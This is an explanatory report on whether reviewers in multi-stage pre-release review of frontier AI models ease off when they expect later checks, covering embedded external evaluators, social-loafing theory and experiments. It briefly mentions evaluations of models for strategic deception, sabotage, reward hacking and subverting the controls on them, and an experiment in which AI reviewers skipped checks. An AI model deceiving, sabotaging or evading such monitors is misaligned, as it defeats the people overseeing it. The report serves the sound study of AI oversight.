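# Testing whether reviewers check less carefully when they expect later checks

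## Reviews in several stages and the question to be tested

Before an AI company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day), several groups may examine it one after another. The company's own staff look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Managers decide whether the evidence is good enough, outside specialists run their own tests, and an auditor may check whether the company kept its safety promises. The point of having several groups is that a later one can catch what an earlier one missed.

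Review in several stages works as well as planned only if each group checks as carefully as it would alone. Reviewers who know that someone else will check after them might take less care, or they might take more because a colleague will see what they missed. Psychologists have grounds for expecting either. The few laboratory experiments on this question have mostly found no loss of care in the person who checks first, but they used small groups. Experimenters can measure the effect in a particular team by planting known errors in review material, telling some reviewers that further checks follow and others that theirs is the only check, and comparing how many of the planted errors each group finds.

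### The stages before release

Internal red-teaming usually comes first. Employees act as attackers and try to make the model deceive its users, help with a weapon or slip past its safeguards, and they also run standard capability tests. At safety sign-off, managers or a committee read the results and decide whether the release can go ahead. In an outside evaluation, people from another organisation test the model with their own methods. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol) in July 2026. It tested for strategic deception and sabotage and compared the model with its pre-release checkpoints (versions saved earlier in development). An audit checks whether the company did what it had committed to do.

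The stages don't always follow that order. Outside evaluators often used to get only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research objected to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally, long before the public sees it. In the autumn of 2026, two companies gave outside evaluators earlier access.

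Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models for dangers, now had "employee-like access". It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The METR team has six members, with company laptops and office space, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news story on the announcement. METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand.

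OpenAI followed on November 16 with four "embedded assessors", which it introduced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their jobs differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. As it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
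- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misaligned behaviour, including failures that the company's "existing tests and monitors may have missed", in OpenAI's words as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Transluce spends six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, and asks how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure by which a model is graded). It set out the plan in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
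- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The third arrangement covers more companies and is much vaguer. In September 2026 the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. In December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same January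 date. The committee's review is the closest thing in the accord to a sign-off, but it covers the company's compliance, not whether a particular model is fit for release. The pledges are not legally binding, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The people at the early stages almost certainly know about the later ones, because their employers announced the arrangements in public and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. The idea of outsiders as a further layer is older than the embedded teams. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI described its work with outside testers as adding "an additional layer of validation for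 key risks". OpenAI also wrote that independent evaluations of GPT-5 "supplement" the ones it runs under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring dangerous capabilities.

Still, this shows only that reviewers know in general that later stages exist. It doesn't show whether a red-teamer thinks of them while reading the two-hundredth transcript of the week, or knows what they cover. They can cover very little. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messages. (OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.) An employee who skips something because "the outsiders will look at it" may be relying on a check that nobody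 will make. Two stages back each other up only where both examine the same material for the same kind of flaw. METR's search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed comes close to meeting this condition, but an audit of whether the company wrote down its internal standards does not.

### What the test measures

A *seeded flaw* is an error that experimenters plant in review material so that they know what there is to find. In an AI review, it might be a transcript that the automated grader passed even though the model lied to a user, or a capability test in which the model scored low only because a broken set-up kept it from opening its tools. Airport checkpoints already use a similar method, inserting fake threat images into X-ray scans of real luggage, because screeners tend to miss things they rarely see.

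The *catch rate* is the share of seeded flaws that a reviewer reports. A reviewer who reports 14 of 20 seeded flaws has a catch rate of 70%. A reviewer who flags every page would catch every seeded flaw but not be useful, so a study also needs to count *false alarms*, which are reports of flaws that don't exist. Real review material also contains mistakes that nobody seeded, so someone has to check each report that matches no seeded flaw before counting it as a false alarm.

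The *first checker* is the person who reviews earlier, and the *second checker* is the one who reviews the same material afterwards. In the *sole-checker condition*, the comparison group, the experimenters tell reviewers that nobody else will check the material. The quantity to estimate is then

$$\Delta = C_{\text{later}} - C_{\text{sole}}$$

where $C_{\text{later}}$ is the catch rate when reviewers believe that later checks follow, and $C_{\text{sole}}$ is the catch rate of the same people, on the same material, when they believe that none do. If expecting a later check lowers the catch rate from 70% to 60%, $\Delta$ is −10 percentage points. A positive $\Delta$ would mean that the expectation makes people more careful.

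No experiment can compare how the same person reviews the same transcript after hearing different messages, because a person can read it for the first time only once. Randomly assigning the messages makes it possible to estimate the average difference across a group.

$\Delta$ measures the effect of changing only what a reviewer believes about the checks to come, with time, tools and pay held fixed. Comparing first checkers with last checkers would not isolate this effect, because a last checker knows both that nobody follows and that somebody came before, and the second fact alone could change how hard they look. $\Delta$ also excludes the effect of resources. A company that trusts its later stages may give early reviewers two days instead of five. Their catch rate would presumably fall, but because of a manager's schedule, not the reviewers' own care. $\Delta$ could therefore be zero in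 a company whose first stage has become quite careless for budget reasons.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose that two checkers work independently, in the strict sense that whether one of them catches a given flaw has no bearing on whether the other does. A flaw escapes the pair only if both miss it. With catch rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the pair therefore catches

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2).$$

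The psychologist Dietlind Cymek (2024) gives the standard example in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. One checker catches 70% of errors. Adding a second checker of equal skill raises the combined rate to 91%, and a third would raise it to 97.3%. These combined rates would be lower if the individual catch rates fell.

| First checker | Second checker | Pair catches | Escapes per 100 flaws |
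|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | n/a | 30 |
| 70% | 70% | 91% | 9 |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 12 |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 16 |
| 45% | 45% | about 70% | about 30 |

When the first checker's catch rate drops by ten points, the pair's catch rate drops by only three, but escapes rise by a third, from 9 to 12 per hundred errors. This proportion does not depend on the second checker. The first checker now misses 40 errors per hundred instead of 30, so escapes rise by a third whatever share of those misses the later stages let through. Adding a third or fourth independent stage reduces the number of escapes but does not change that ratio.

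If only the first checker becomes less careful, two checks still do better than one, because the second checker catches 70% alone and anything else the first one finds adds to that. For the pair to do no better than a single checker at 70%, both have to slip. If each catches a share $p$, this happens when $1 - (1 - p)^2 = 0.7$, which gives $p = 1 - \sqrt{0.3}$, or about 45%. Each checker would have to lose 25 points, and a much smaller loss would be enough to cause concern. A negative $\Delta$ of ordinary size would therefore be a poor argument for abolishing a stage of review, though a good one against telling a board that two stages at 70% amount to 91%.

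A second reason to distrust the 91% is that some flaws are harder to find than others, and when one competent reviewer misses a flaw, the next tends to miss it too. Suppose half of the flaws are easy and each checker catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each checker catches 45%. Each checker still averages 70%. Together they catch nearly all of the easy flaws but only about 70% of the hard ones, which makes roughly 85% overall and leaves 15 flaws per hundred undetected instead of 9. This shortfall is bigger than the one from a ten-point drop in the first checker, even though both checkers in this example worked exactly as hard as they would have alone.

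Comparing a team's results with the formula therefore cannot show whether reviewers are easing off. Cymek notes that people who work redundantly are rarely independent in practice, so some gap will nearly always appear. The test has to compare the individual checker's catch rate when they expect later checks with their catch rate when they don't.

### Copying is a separate problem

A double check is *blinded* if the second checker does not see the first checker's findings, and *non-blinded* if they do. Much of the outside review of AI models is non-blinded, often unavoidably. For example, Transluce cannot assess OpenAI's internal evaluations without seeing them. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the company's own assessment of the dangers from its models. For that review, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review of the same report, as METR disclosed in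 its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

A second checker who sees earlier findings may rely on them, confirming what the first checker marked and skimming the rest. In Cymek's non-blinded experiment, the second inspectors searched the images for less time than the first. But reviewers who see earlier findings can disagree with them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August edition. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, though it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

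Copying and easing off can reduce the total share of errors caught by the same amount. Two checkers who each catch 70% of errors should together catch 91% if they work independently. If the second only confirms what the first found, the pair catches 70%, about the same as two independent checkers who each catch 45%. Hiding the first checker's findings prevents copying, but the first checker still knows that someone else comes next and may still ease off. The measurement of $\Delta$ therefore uses only first checkers' reports, filed before anyone else works on the material.

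The experimenters still have to decide what kind of later check to describe to the reviewers. If a reviewer's findings will go to a named colleague, there is a real chance that someone will identify and judge the reviewer's personal contribution, which psychologists call *evaluation potential*. That chance is much smaller if the second checker starts afresh and nobody compares the two lists of findings. "Others will check this after you" covers both situations, and $\Delta$ may differ between them.

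## Why expecting a later check could lower or raise effort

A later check makes a missed flaw less likely to do harm, but it also makes the reviewer who missed it more likely to be identified. Most theories of effort in groups focus on one of these effects, so they differ on whether $\Delta$ should be negative or positive.

### Effort that no longer seems to matter

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. The psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams proposed the best-known explanation, the collective effort model, in 1993. According to the model, people work hard on a shared task only if they expect the work to bring them something they value, which takes three links:

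1. Trying harder improves the person's own performance.
2. The person's performance improves the group's result.
3. The group's result brings something the person values, such as praise, pay or the knowledge that a product is safe.

Motivation is the product of these links, so it disappears if any of them is missing. Announcing a later check weakens the link between finding a flaw and the team's result, but not the link between trying and finding, since careful reading still turns up as many flaws. When there is only one checker, every catch keeps a flaw out of the release. If a later checker would find 70% of whatever slips through, only 30% of the first checker's catches change what is released.

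In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey apply the model to people who check the work of an automated system. One diligent person can usually verify everything, so people who know this may do less when someone else has the same job. But the model doesn't always predict less effort. If a company counts and rewards each reviewer's own catches, reviewers have a reason to work carefully even when it doesn't change the team's result.

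Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, studied the weakened link directly. They argued that people try less when the group seems able to succeed without them. In their first experiment, 189 students worked in groups of two, four or eight. On some tasks only the best member's score counted for the group, and on others only the worst member's. Ability had opposite effects on effort in the two kinds of task, which would fit weak members feeling dispensable when the best score counts and strong members feeling dispensable when the worst score counts. Group size had no effect in this experiment, which Kerr and Bruun attributed to a fault in the procedure. After they fixed it, effort fell as group size increased.

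When several reviewers look for flaws, only the best score counts, because one catch is enough. Kerr and Bruun could also identify each member's contribution at every group size, yet effort still fell, so putting reviewers' names on their reports may not be enough to keep them careful. However, being named on a report is a weaker incentive than knowing that a colleague can point to the transcript in which the reviewer overlooked a lie.

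### Guards who rely on one another

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. One of several reasons he gave in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) was "social shirking", meaning that guards who know others are on duty may leave the job to them.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) gives a numerical example of how adding guards can reduce security. In the example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards at 60% each are 84% effective together, by the same formula as for two independent checkers. Combined effectiveness then falls to 83% with three guards, 76% with four, 56% with five and zero with six.

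That collapse follows from subtracting a fixed 15 points for each added guard. Bunn shows that if each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the team's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards, then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. No public data existed on which curve was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site.

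Bunn also thought that having more colleagues could make guards more effective. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from a real attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stand and fight. Similarly, a reviewer who sees no point in starting on ten thousand transcripts alone might be willing to start if other reviewers were checking them too.

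Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* builds Sagan's assumptions into a simulation of a growing guard force. In the simulation, shirking wasted some of the extra guards but did not by itself make the site less secure. Security fell because the chance of hiring a traitor rose as the force grew, a problem with no obvious counterpart in model review.

The design researcher Don Norman extended the argument from guards, who work side by side, to reviewers, who often work in sequence. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) asks who would take extra steps to check something that several people have already vetted and several more will vet later. His example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the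 problem, but the crash is weak evidence for that because hard-working reviewers can also all miss the same flaw.

### The free-rider model

In *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005), the economist Lian Cheng turned Sagan's argument into a short mathematical model. A team of $n$ people each look independently for an error in the same system. The error is present with probability $\pi_0$, and member $i$ misses it with probability $\pi_i$. If everyone misses it, the system crashes and every member receives the same punishment $B$. Looking takes effort, and $c(\pi_i)$ is the burden of that effort on member $i$. The burden is zero for someone who doesn't look at all, rises ever more steeply as the miss rate falls, and becomes infinite for someone who never misses anything.

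Each member takes the others' miss rates as given and chooses their own to minimise expected punishment plus effort:

$$\pi_0\,\pi_1\pi_2\cdots\pi_n\,B + c(\pi_i).$$

A member's care makes a difference only when an error is present and everyone else has missed it. The benefit of lowering one's own miss rate slightly is therefore $\pi_0 B$ times the probability that all the others miss. Members keep improving until this benefit no longer covers the extra effort. If they all end up with the same miss rate $\pi$, it satisfies

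$$\pi_0\,\pi^{\,n-1}B = -c'(\pi),$$

where $-c'(\pi)$ is the marginal cost, the effort needed for one more small reduction in misses.

Adding a member makes it less likely that everyone else misses the error, so the benefit of care shrinks while its cost stays the same. Each member therefore accepts a higher miss rate. Cheng proves that this happens whatever the exact shape of the cost curve, so $\Delta$ is always negative under these assumptions.

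Even if each member checks less carefully, the team as a whole may not get worse, because an extra reviewer still helps. Cheng shows that the result depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the marginal cost of care falls when the miss rate rises by 1%. If this is above 1, a small reduction in care saves a lot of effort, so members ease off only slightly and a bigger team catches more. If it is below 1, they ease off so much that a bigger team catches less.

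Cheng gives no numerical example, but the equation is easy to solve for a checker who catches 70% of errors when working alone. The table assumes that the elasticity stays constant over the relevant range.

| Elasticity | Each of two checkers catches | The pair catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 55% |
| 1 | 45% | 70% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| No easing off | 70% | 91% |

An elasticity of 1 is less of a special case than it looks, because it follows from the classic assumption in the mathematics of search that each further minute of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this assumption to model how people check drafts written by AI. In Cheng's model, it implies that two checkers together spend exactly as much time as one would alone, and catch exactly as many errors.

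In Cheng's model, people are penalized only after a crash, not for a miss that a colleague catches. A penalty for caught misses is the main reason a later check might make people more careful, so it would be a mistake to read the model as a forecast.

### Being found out, and making up for others

A sole checker's misses may never be found, or may be found only months after release, when nobody remembers who read which transcript. A second checker who goes through the same material can list those misses within days. Announcing a later check can therefore increase evaluation potential, which gives a reviewer who cares about their reputation a reason to look harder than they would alone. Psychologists have long regarded making individual work visible as a remedy for loafing, and *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes a test of whether individual feedback works for people who monitor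 a machine in pairs.

Expecting a later check can raise effort because it may expose what the first checker missed. This incentive disappears if nobody compares the two sets of findings, and it weakens if the second checker mostly copies the first report. But a first checker who expects copying also has little reason to ease off, because nobody else is really checking.

*Social compensation* could also raise effort. Williams and Karau (1991), in *Social loafing and social compensation*, proposed that people work harder in a group than alone if they expect their co-workers to do badly and find the task meaningful. An experienced red-teamer who thinks the outside evaluators have too little time might therefore take extra care.

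When a group adds up its members' output, a strong member can work harder to make up for a weak one. In checking, by contrast, a first reviewer followed by a useless second one is no worse off than a sole reviewer. Concern for the result gives the first reviewer a reason not to ease off, but it's hard to see why they would work harder than they would alone. One possible reason is that a weak later check gives managers false confidence, so they release a model they would otherwise have held back. If so, the first reviewer has more to prevent than a sole reviewer does.

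The effect also depends on why people expect their partner to do badly. *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993) describes an experiment by Norbert Kerr in which people pumped air to reach a target. They eased off when a capable partner worked hard, which is ordinary free-riding, but also when a capable partner slacked, apparently because they didn't want to be exploited. They kept up their effort when the slacker worked alongside them for a separate score, so they weren't just imitating the slacker. A first checker may therefore compensate for a later checker who seems unable to do the job, but stop trying if the later checker seems able but unwilling.

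Feeling needed can raise effort even without a weak partner. Gockel, Kerr and colleagues (2008) point out in *Indispensability and group identification as sources of task motivation* that theories based on how much a member's effort matters can explain gains as well as losses. Researchers who stress people's identification with their group have challenged that account. An economics experiment, *Effort And Performance*, examined the opposing effects of free-riding and a sense of responsibility to the group. Free-riding was stronger when members shared the outcome but couldn't communicate. Groups whose members could interact did better than both the groups that couldn't communicate and individuals working alone. Blinded double checks prevent much of that interaction, so they may lose some of this benefit.

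### What a miss costs the reviewer

Measuring a missed error in minutes of work puts the two effects of a later check on the same scale. In an example from Lijo's paper, a reviewer receives a short brief with nine financial figures. Checking each one against the company's filings takes 3 minutes, or 27 minutes for all nine. An error that reaches the client takes 600 minutes to sort out. If a share $q$ of briefs contain an error, skipping the check adds $600q$ minutes of later work per brief on average. A full check finds any error there is, so it saves time on average when $600q$ is more than 27, that is, when $q$ is above 4.5%.

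Lijo's example has no later stage, so what follows is this report's own extension. Suppose that a later stage catches 70% of the errors that escape the reviewer. A miss now does damage only 30% of the time, so the average time lost to a miss falls from 600 minutes to 180. The reviewer should check only if more than 15% of briefs (27/180) contain an error. If the reviewer believes that the true share is 10%, announcing the later stage is enough on its own to make them stop checking.

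Now suppose that being shown to have missed an error costs the reviewer the equivalent of $X$ minutes, in embarrassment, explanations or damage to a career. This happens in the 70% of cases in which the later stage catches the error, so the threshold becomes

$$q = \frac{27}{180 + 0.7X}.$$

At $X = 60$ the threshold is about 12%, still above the sole checker's 4.5%. It falls to the same 4.5% at $X = 600$ and to about 2.6% at $X = 1{,}200$. The later check therefore lowers effort when $X$ is under 600 and raises it when $X$ is over 600.

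The 70% does not affect the crossover point. If the later stage catches a share $r$ of the escapes, a miss costs $(1-r) \times 600 + rX$ on average, which is more than 600 whenever $X$ is more than 600. A more reliable later stage makes the change in effort larger but cannot reverse its direction.

The 600 minutes represent the harm an escaped error does to the reviewer, but in a company most of the damage falls on other people. A reviewer who feels only 60 of the 600 minutes would become more careful as soon as $X$ exceeded 60. Few reviewers would put being shown up by a colleague at 600 minutes, but the later check can still raise effort if being caught out feels worse than being partly responsible for a flaw that gets through. For a reviewer whose misses nobody ever traces, $X$ is close to zero and the later check can only lower effort.

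The thresholds also show how an experiment might find no effect. When $X$ is zero, only reviewers who think that between 4.5% and 15% of the material is flawed change what they do. A reviewer who thinks that 30% is flawed checks everything with or without a later stage, and one who thinks that 2% is flawed checks nothing in either case. Opposing influences on effort can also cancel out. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, found that inspectors who expected a later check worked as hard as those who did not, and suggested loafing, compensation and the limits of the method as possible explanations.

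Lijo's reviewers were instances of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Unlike real people, they had the costs spelled out for them in the prompt. When told the true error rate, almost all of them checked either none or all of the nine figures, and the shift from none to all came at an error rate of about 4.5%. At 2%, three in four checked nothing. At 5%, just over half checked everything, and from 10% upwards all of them did.

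Lijo then told some reviewers that the rate was 3% when it was really 30%. They looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Reviewers who knew the true rate let no wrong figures through. Across the experiment, every reviewer who looked at a line that exposed an error corrected the error, so wrong figures got through only because reviewers looked at less.

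A later check would affect the same calculation by changing how much a miss matters instead of the chance of an error. Lijo did not test a later check, used only one model as the reviewer, and says explicitly that the results are not direct evidence about people. But they do show that a reviewer fully able to catch an error may not look for it if the calculation favors not looking.

The theories' predictions differ most when reviewers learn more about the later check. In the table, the "announced" column compares first checkers with sole checkers. The other two columns compare first checkers who know more about the later check with those who know only that one follows.

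| Theory | Later check announced | Known to be reliable | Sees the first checker's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective effort model | Less effort, unless individual catches bring rewards | Less | More, if someone judges the findings |
| Dispensability | Less | Less | More if the second checker is likely to copy, otherwise no change |
| Shirking | Less | Less | No clear prediction |
| Cheng's free-rider model | Less | Less | No change, since only a crash brings punishment |
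| Evaluation potential | More, if someone can trace misses | More, since more misses come to light | More, unless the second checker just copies |
| Social compensation | More, if reviewers expect a poor check | Less, since there is nothing to make up for | No clear prediction |
| Cost example | Less if $X$ is under 600, more if it is over 600 | A larger change in the same direction | More, if exposure becomes costlier ($X$ rises) |

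## Experiments in which people check at the same time

Two people working together often produce less than twice what one produces alone, sometimes because they get in each other's way or pull on a rope at slightly different moments, even if both try as hard as they would alone. To measure effort separately, experimenters need each person to work alone while believing that others are working too. Psychologists developed a way to do this in the 1970s, and later experiments on checking use the same method.

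### Imagined partners

*The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) retested an old report that people pull less hard on a rope in groups. In that report, pairs supposedly managed 93% of the sum of their individual pulls, and groups of eight only 49%. The 1974 study tested 102 students and found a smaller drop, to 78% in groups of six. That drop could still have been entirely due to people pulling at slightly different times.

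In their second experiment, 36 blindfolded men pulled a rope, sometimes believing that up to five others were pulling with them. The others were the experimenters' assistants, who only pretended to pull. One stood just behind the participant, swayed the rope an inch or two and occasionally grunted. No participant became suspicious. Each man pulled at about 90% of his solo strength when he believed he had one partner and 85% when he believed he had two. Because he was actually pulling alone, poor timing between partners could not explain the drop. A third, fourth or fifth imagined partner made no further difference.

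Bunn assumes no such levelling off in the examples about nuclear guards. If checkers behave like the men pulling the rope, most of the loss in care comes from adding the first one or two colleagues, and a company that already has two later stages would lose little more by adding a third.

Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, noticed a flaw in the rope experiment. Between their own turns, participants watched the assistants pull, so they knew that anyone who wasn't pulling was watching. A man had five spectators when he pulled alone and none when he pulled "with" five others, so he might have pulled harder alone because of the audience.

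Latane and colleagues kept the audience constant by testing six men at a time. The men wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of a shouting crowd, and they shouted as loudly as they could. The experimenters could give one man separate instructions through his headphones, so that he believed others were shouting with him while the others knew that he was shouting alone. The men shouted at 82% of their solo intensity with one imagined partner and at 74% with five. Real groups of six reached 36% of their potential. Latane and colleagues attributed about half of the overall shortfall to reduced effort, which they named social loafing, and the rest to poor coordination.

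The problem of the audience returns in any test on reviewers, because a later checker is both a helper and a possible spectator.

The shouting experiment also had a weakness that its designers recognised. The same men shouted alone and in groups, so they may have held back in the groups to save their strength for the trials in which the experimenters could score them individually. Reviewers who know that today's batch gets a second check and tomorrow's doesn't could likewise save their effort for tomorrow's. The measured $\Delta$ would then be worse than in a company where every batch gets a second check.

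Shouting is very different from reading transcripts. The task most like review in this early work was evaluating poems and editorials, in a 1977 experiment that Latane and colleagues mention. Participants reported less mental effort when they were among several anonymous evaluators than when they alone were responsible.

### Monitoring a simulated chemical plant

Research on checking machines began in 2000, when Linda Skitka and colleagues found that pairs monitoring an automated system made as many errors as individuals. The researchers had not recorded how closely each person watched, so they couldn't tell whether the partners had watched less carefully or had simply missed the same things.

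Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin built a simulation that records every click. The participant runs part of a chemical plant and has three jobs. The first is to order chemicals by doing mental arithmetic, with each sum disappearing after ten seconds. The second is to change the coolant by opening and closing valves. The third is to monitor an automated system that reports on one reaction chamber after another ("temperature high", say) and proposes what to do. The participant can click to reveal two readings and verify the report, or let it pass, and it disappears after five seconds. Someone who spot-checks an automated grader's verdicts on transcripts while other work is waiting is in much the same position.

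Domeinski and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2007. As Cymek and colleagues summarise it, people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system verified fewer reports than people who worked alone, and were more likely to miss a failure. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel found the same with 46 participants in three groups. The first group worked alone, the second worked with a crewmate, and the third worked with a crewmate but expected the experimenters to track each person's monitoring and report back on it. The second group verified less than both other groups and more often missed unexpected failures.

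Neither experiment could show whether two people who each check less carefully still do better together than one person who checks carefully. Participants working alone performed so close to the maximum that pairs could hardly do better.

Cymek and colleagues designed their 2016 experiment to answer that question. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, each saw 144 chamber reports in about 48 minutes. The experimenters told some of them that the person at the next desk, behind a partition, was monitoring the same chambers. They also said that only the team's score would count, and that a failure found by either partner would count for both. To make the partnership convincing, the experimenters had these participants wait for their partner to type in a network address before starting. The two computers did not actually work together, but the experimenters could combine the partners' records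 afterwards.

| | Reports verified | Left unverified |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| One member of a pair | 85 | 59 |
| Both members of a pair combined | 125 | 19 |
| Both combined, if neither had eased off | 137 | 7 |

The first three rows give the averages that Cymek and colleagues measured. The last row applies the formula for independent checkers to the solo rate of 78%.

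People with a partner verified a quarter fewer reports than people working alone. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, because the pairs' advantage over the solo participants was not statistically significant. But on their averages, loafing removed only about half of the benefit. A second person cut the number of unverified reports from 32 to 19, and without loafing it would have fallen to about 7. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of the size the pairs showed.

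The loss also grew with time. As the 48 minutes went on, people working alone verified slightly more reports and people with a partner slightly fewer. The pairs were clearly ahead for the first eight minutes or so, and then the solo participants nearly caught up. If loafing usually develops this way, a half-hour experiment on reviewers would understate the loafing over several weeks of review, though nobody has followed the trend beyond a single session.

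In a questionnaire afterwards, participants with a partner reported feeling less solely responsible for the monitoring, as the experimenters intended. But they reported no less motivation and rated their own performance no lower, so asking them would not have shown whether they had eased off.

The 2016 experiment could not show how many failures people would have caught, because the automated system never failed. The experimenters left failures out on purpose, so that participants would come to trust the system as operators trust reliable machines. Cymek measured how many failures people caught in the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, where the system made errors that participants could find, similar to seeded flaws. People who shared the task, and expected only the team's result to count, found 25% fewer errors than people who worked alone. Even their combined result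 was no better than that of one person.

A 25% loss is not enough to produce that last result by itself. Suppose that a person working alone catches a share $s$ of the failures and each member of a pair catches $0.75s$. If the partners miss failures independently, the pair does no better than one person only when

$$1 - (1 - 0.75s)^2 \le s,$$

which requires $s$ to be at least 8/9, or about 89%. At a solo catch rate of 70%, the pair would still catch 77%. So either the solo participants found nearly everything, or the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect the pairs' advantage.

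### Individual feedback as a remedy

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* and the 2013 experiment both tested whether expecting feedback on their own monitoring keeps people from checking less when they work with a partner. In 2013, people who expected feedback reduced their monitoring less than those who didn't. In the later experiments, partners who expected individual feedback verified about as many reports and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as a pair they did better than one person.

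The experimenters had promised to give the feedback after the session, so the effect came from expecting feedback and can't have come from learning to monitor better. The promise may have worked by making each person's contribution visible, as the theory of evaluation potential predicts. But neither design included people who worked alone and also expected feedback. A promise of feedback might make everyone try harder, including people with no partner to rely on, and this general increase in effort could hide some remaining loafing.

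The distinction hardly matters to a company that only wants careful reviewers, but it matters for estimating $\Delta$, since the experimenters would have to promise the same feedback to reviewers who expect a later check and to those who don't. It also affects how far to trust the remedy, because identifying each member's contribution did not stop effort from falling in Kerr and Bruun's experiments.

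Feedback is easy to give in a simulation because the computer records which reports were wrong. No such record exists for a new AI model, so a company can tell reviewers what they missed only if it plants some flaws itself or if someone else examines the same material and compares the findings. A later check can therefore supply the individual feedback that removed the loss in the Berlin experiment, as long as someone shows the first reviewer the comparison.

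### Checking separately or together

McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the recent experiments on double checking, reported in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. They asked 198 people, all working in pairs, to spot misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than pairs who checked together.

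This is a good reason to keep two reviewers apart, but it doesn't show whether having a partner makes people less careful. Testing that requires a comparison group who work alone, and McMullan and colleagues had none. Both kinds of pair may have been less careful than people working alone, or neither may have been. Collaborators could also have done worse without trying any less, for instance because one of them deferred to the other's mistaken judgement.

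People were more accurate at matching one piece of information against another than at tasks that required them to analyse and combine information. Interruptions made no measurable difference. Review before a release includes both matching, such as checking that a score in a summary agrees with the log, and analysis, such as deciding whether a model's odd explanation was a lie. The chemical plant experiment tests only something close to matching, since the two readings either fit the machine's report or don't.

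### How common is loafing?

The 1993 paper in which Karau and Williams proposed the collective effort model was also a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. Across 78 studies, people working in groups put in less effort than people working alone, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, the typical group member would put in more effort than only about a third of people working alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), the Berlin researchers' experiment on checking after a robot, summarises the conditions that made this loafing worse. People loafed more when nobody could evaluate individual contributions, when their co-worker was good at the task, and when members' contributions duplicated one another, which sound much like the conditions of redundant review. They also loafed more when they saw little value in the task.

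If the two groups in the 2016 plant experiment were the same size, with 18 people each, the loss was roughly 0.74 standard deviations, which is larger than that average. But with groups this small, only a difference of about 0.68 or more would have been statistically significant. Such small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so the average of 0.44 may be a better guess for a similar task.

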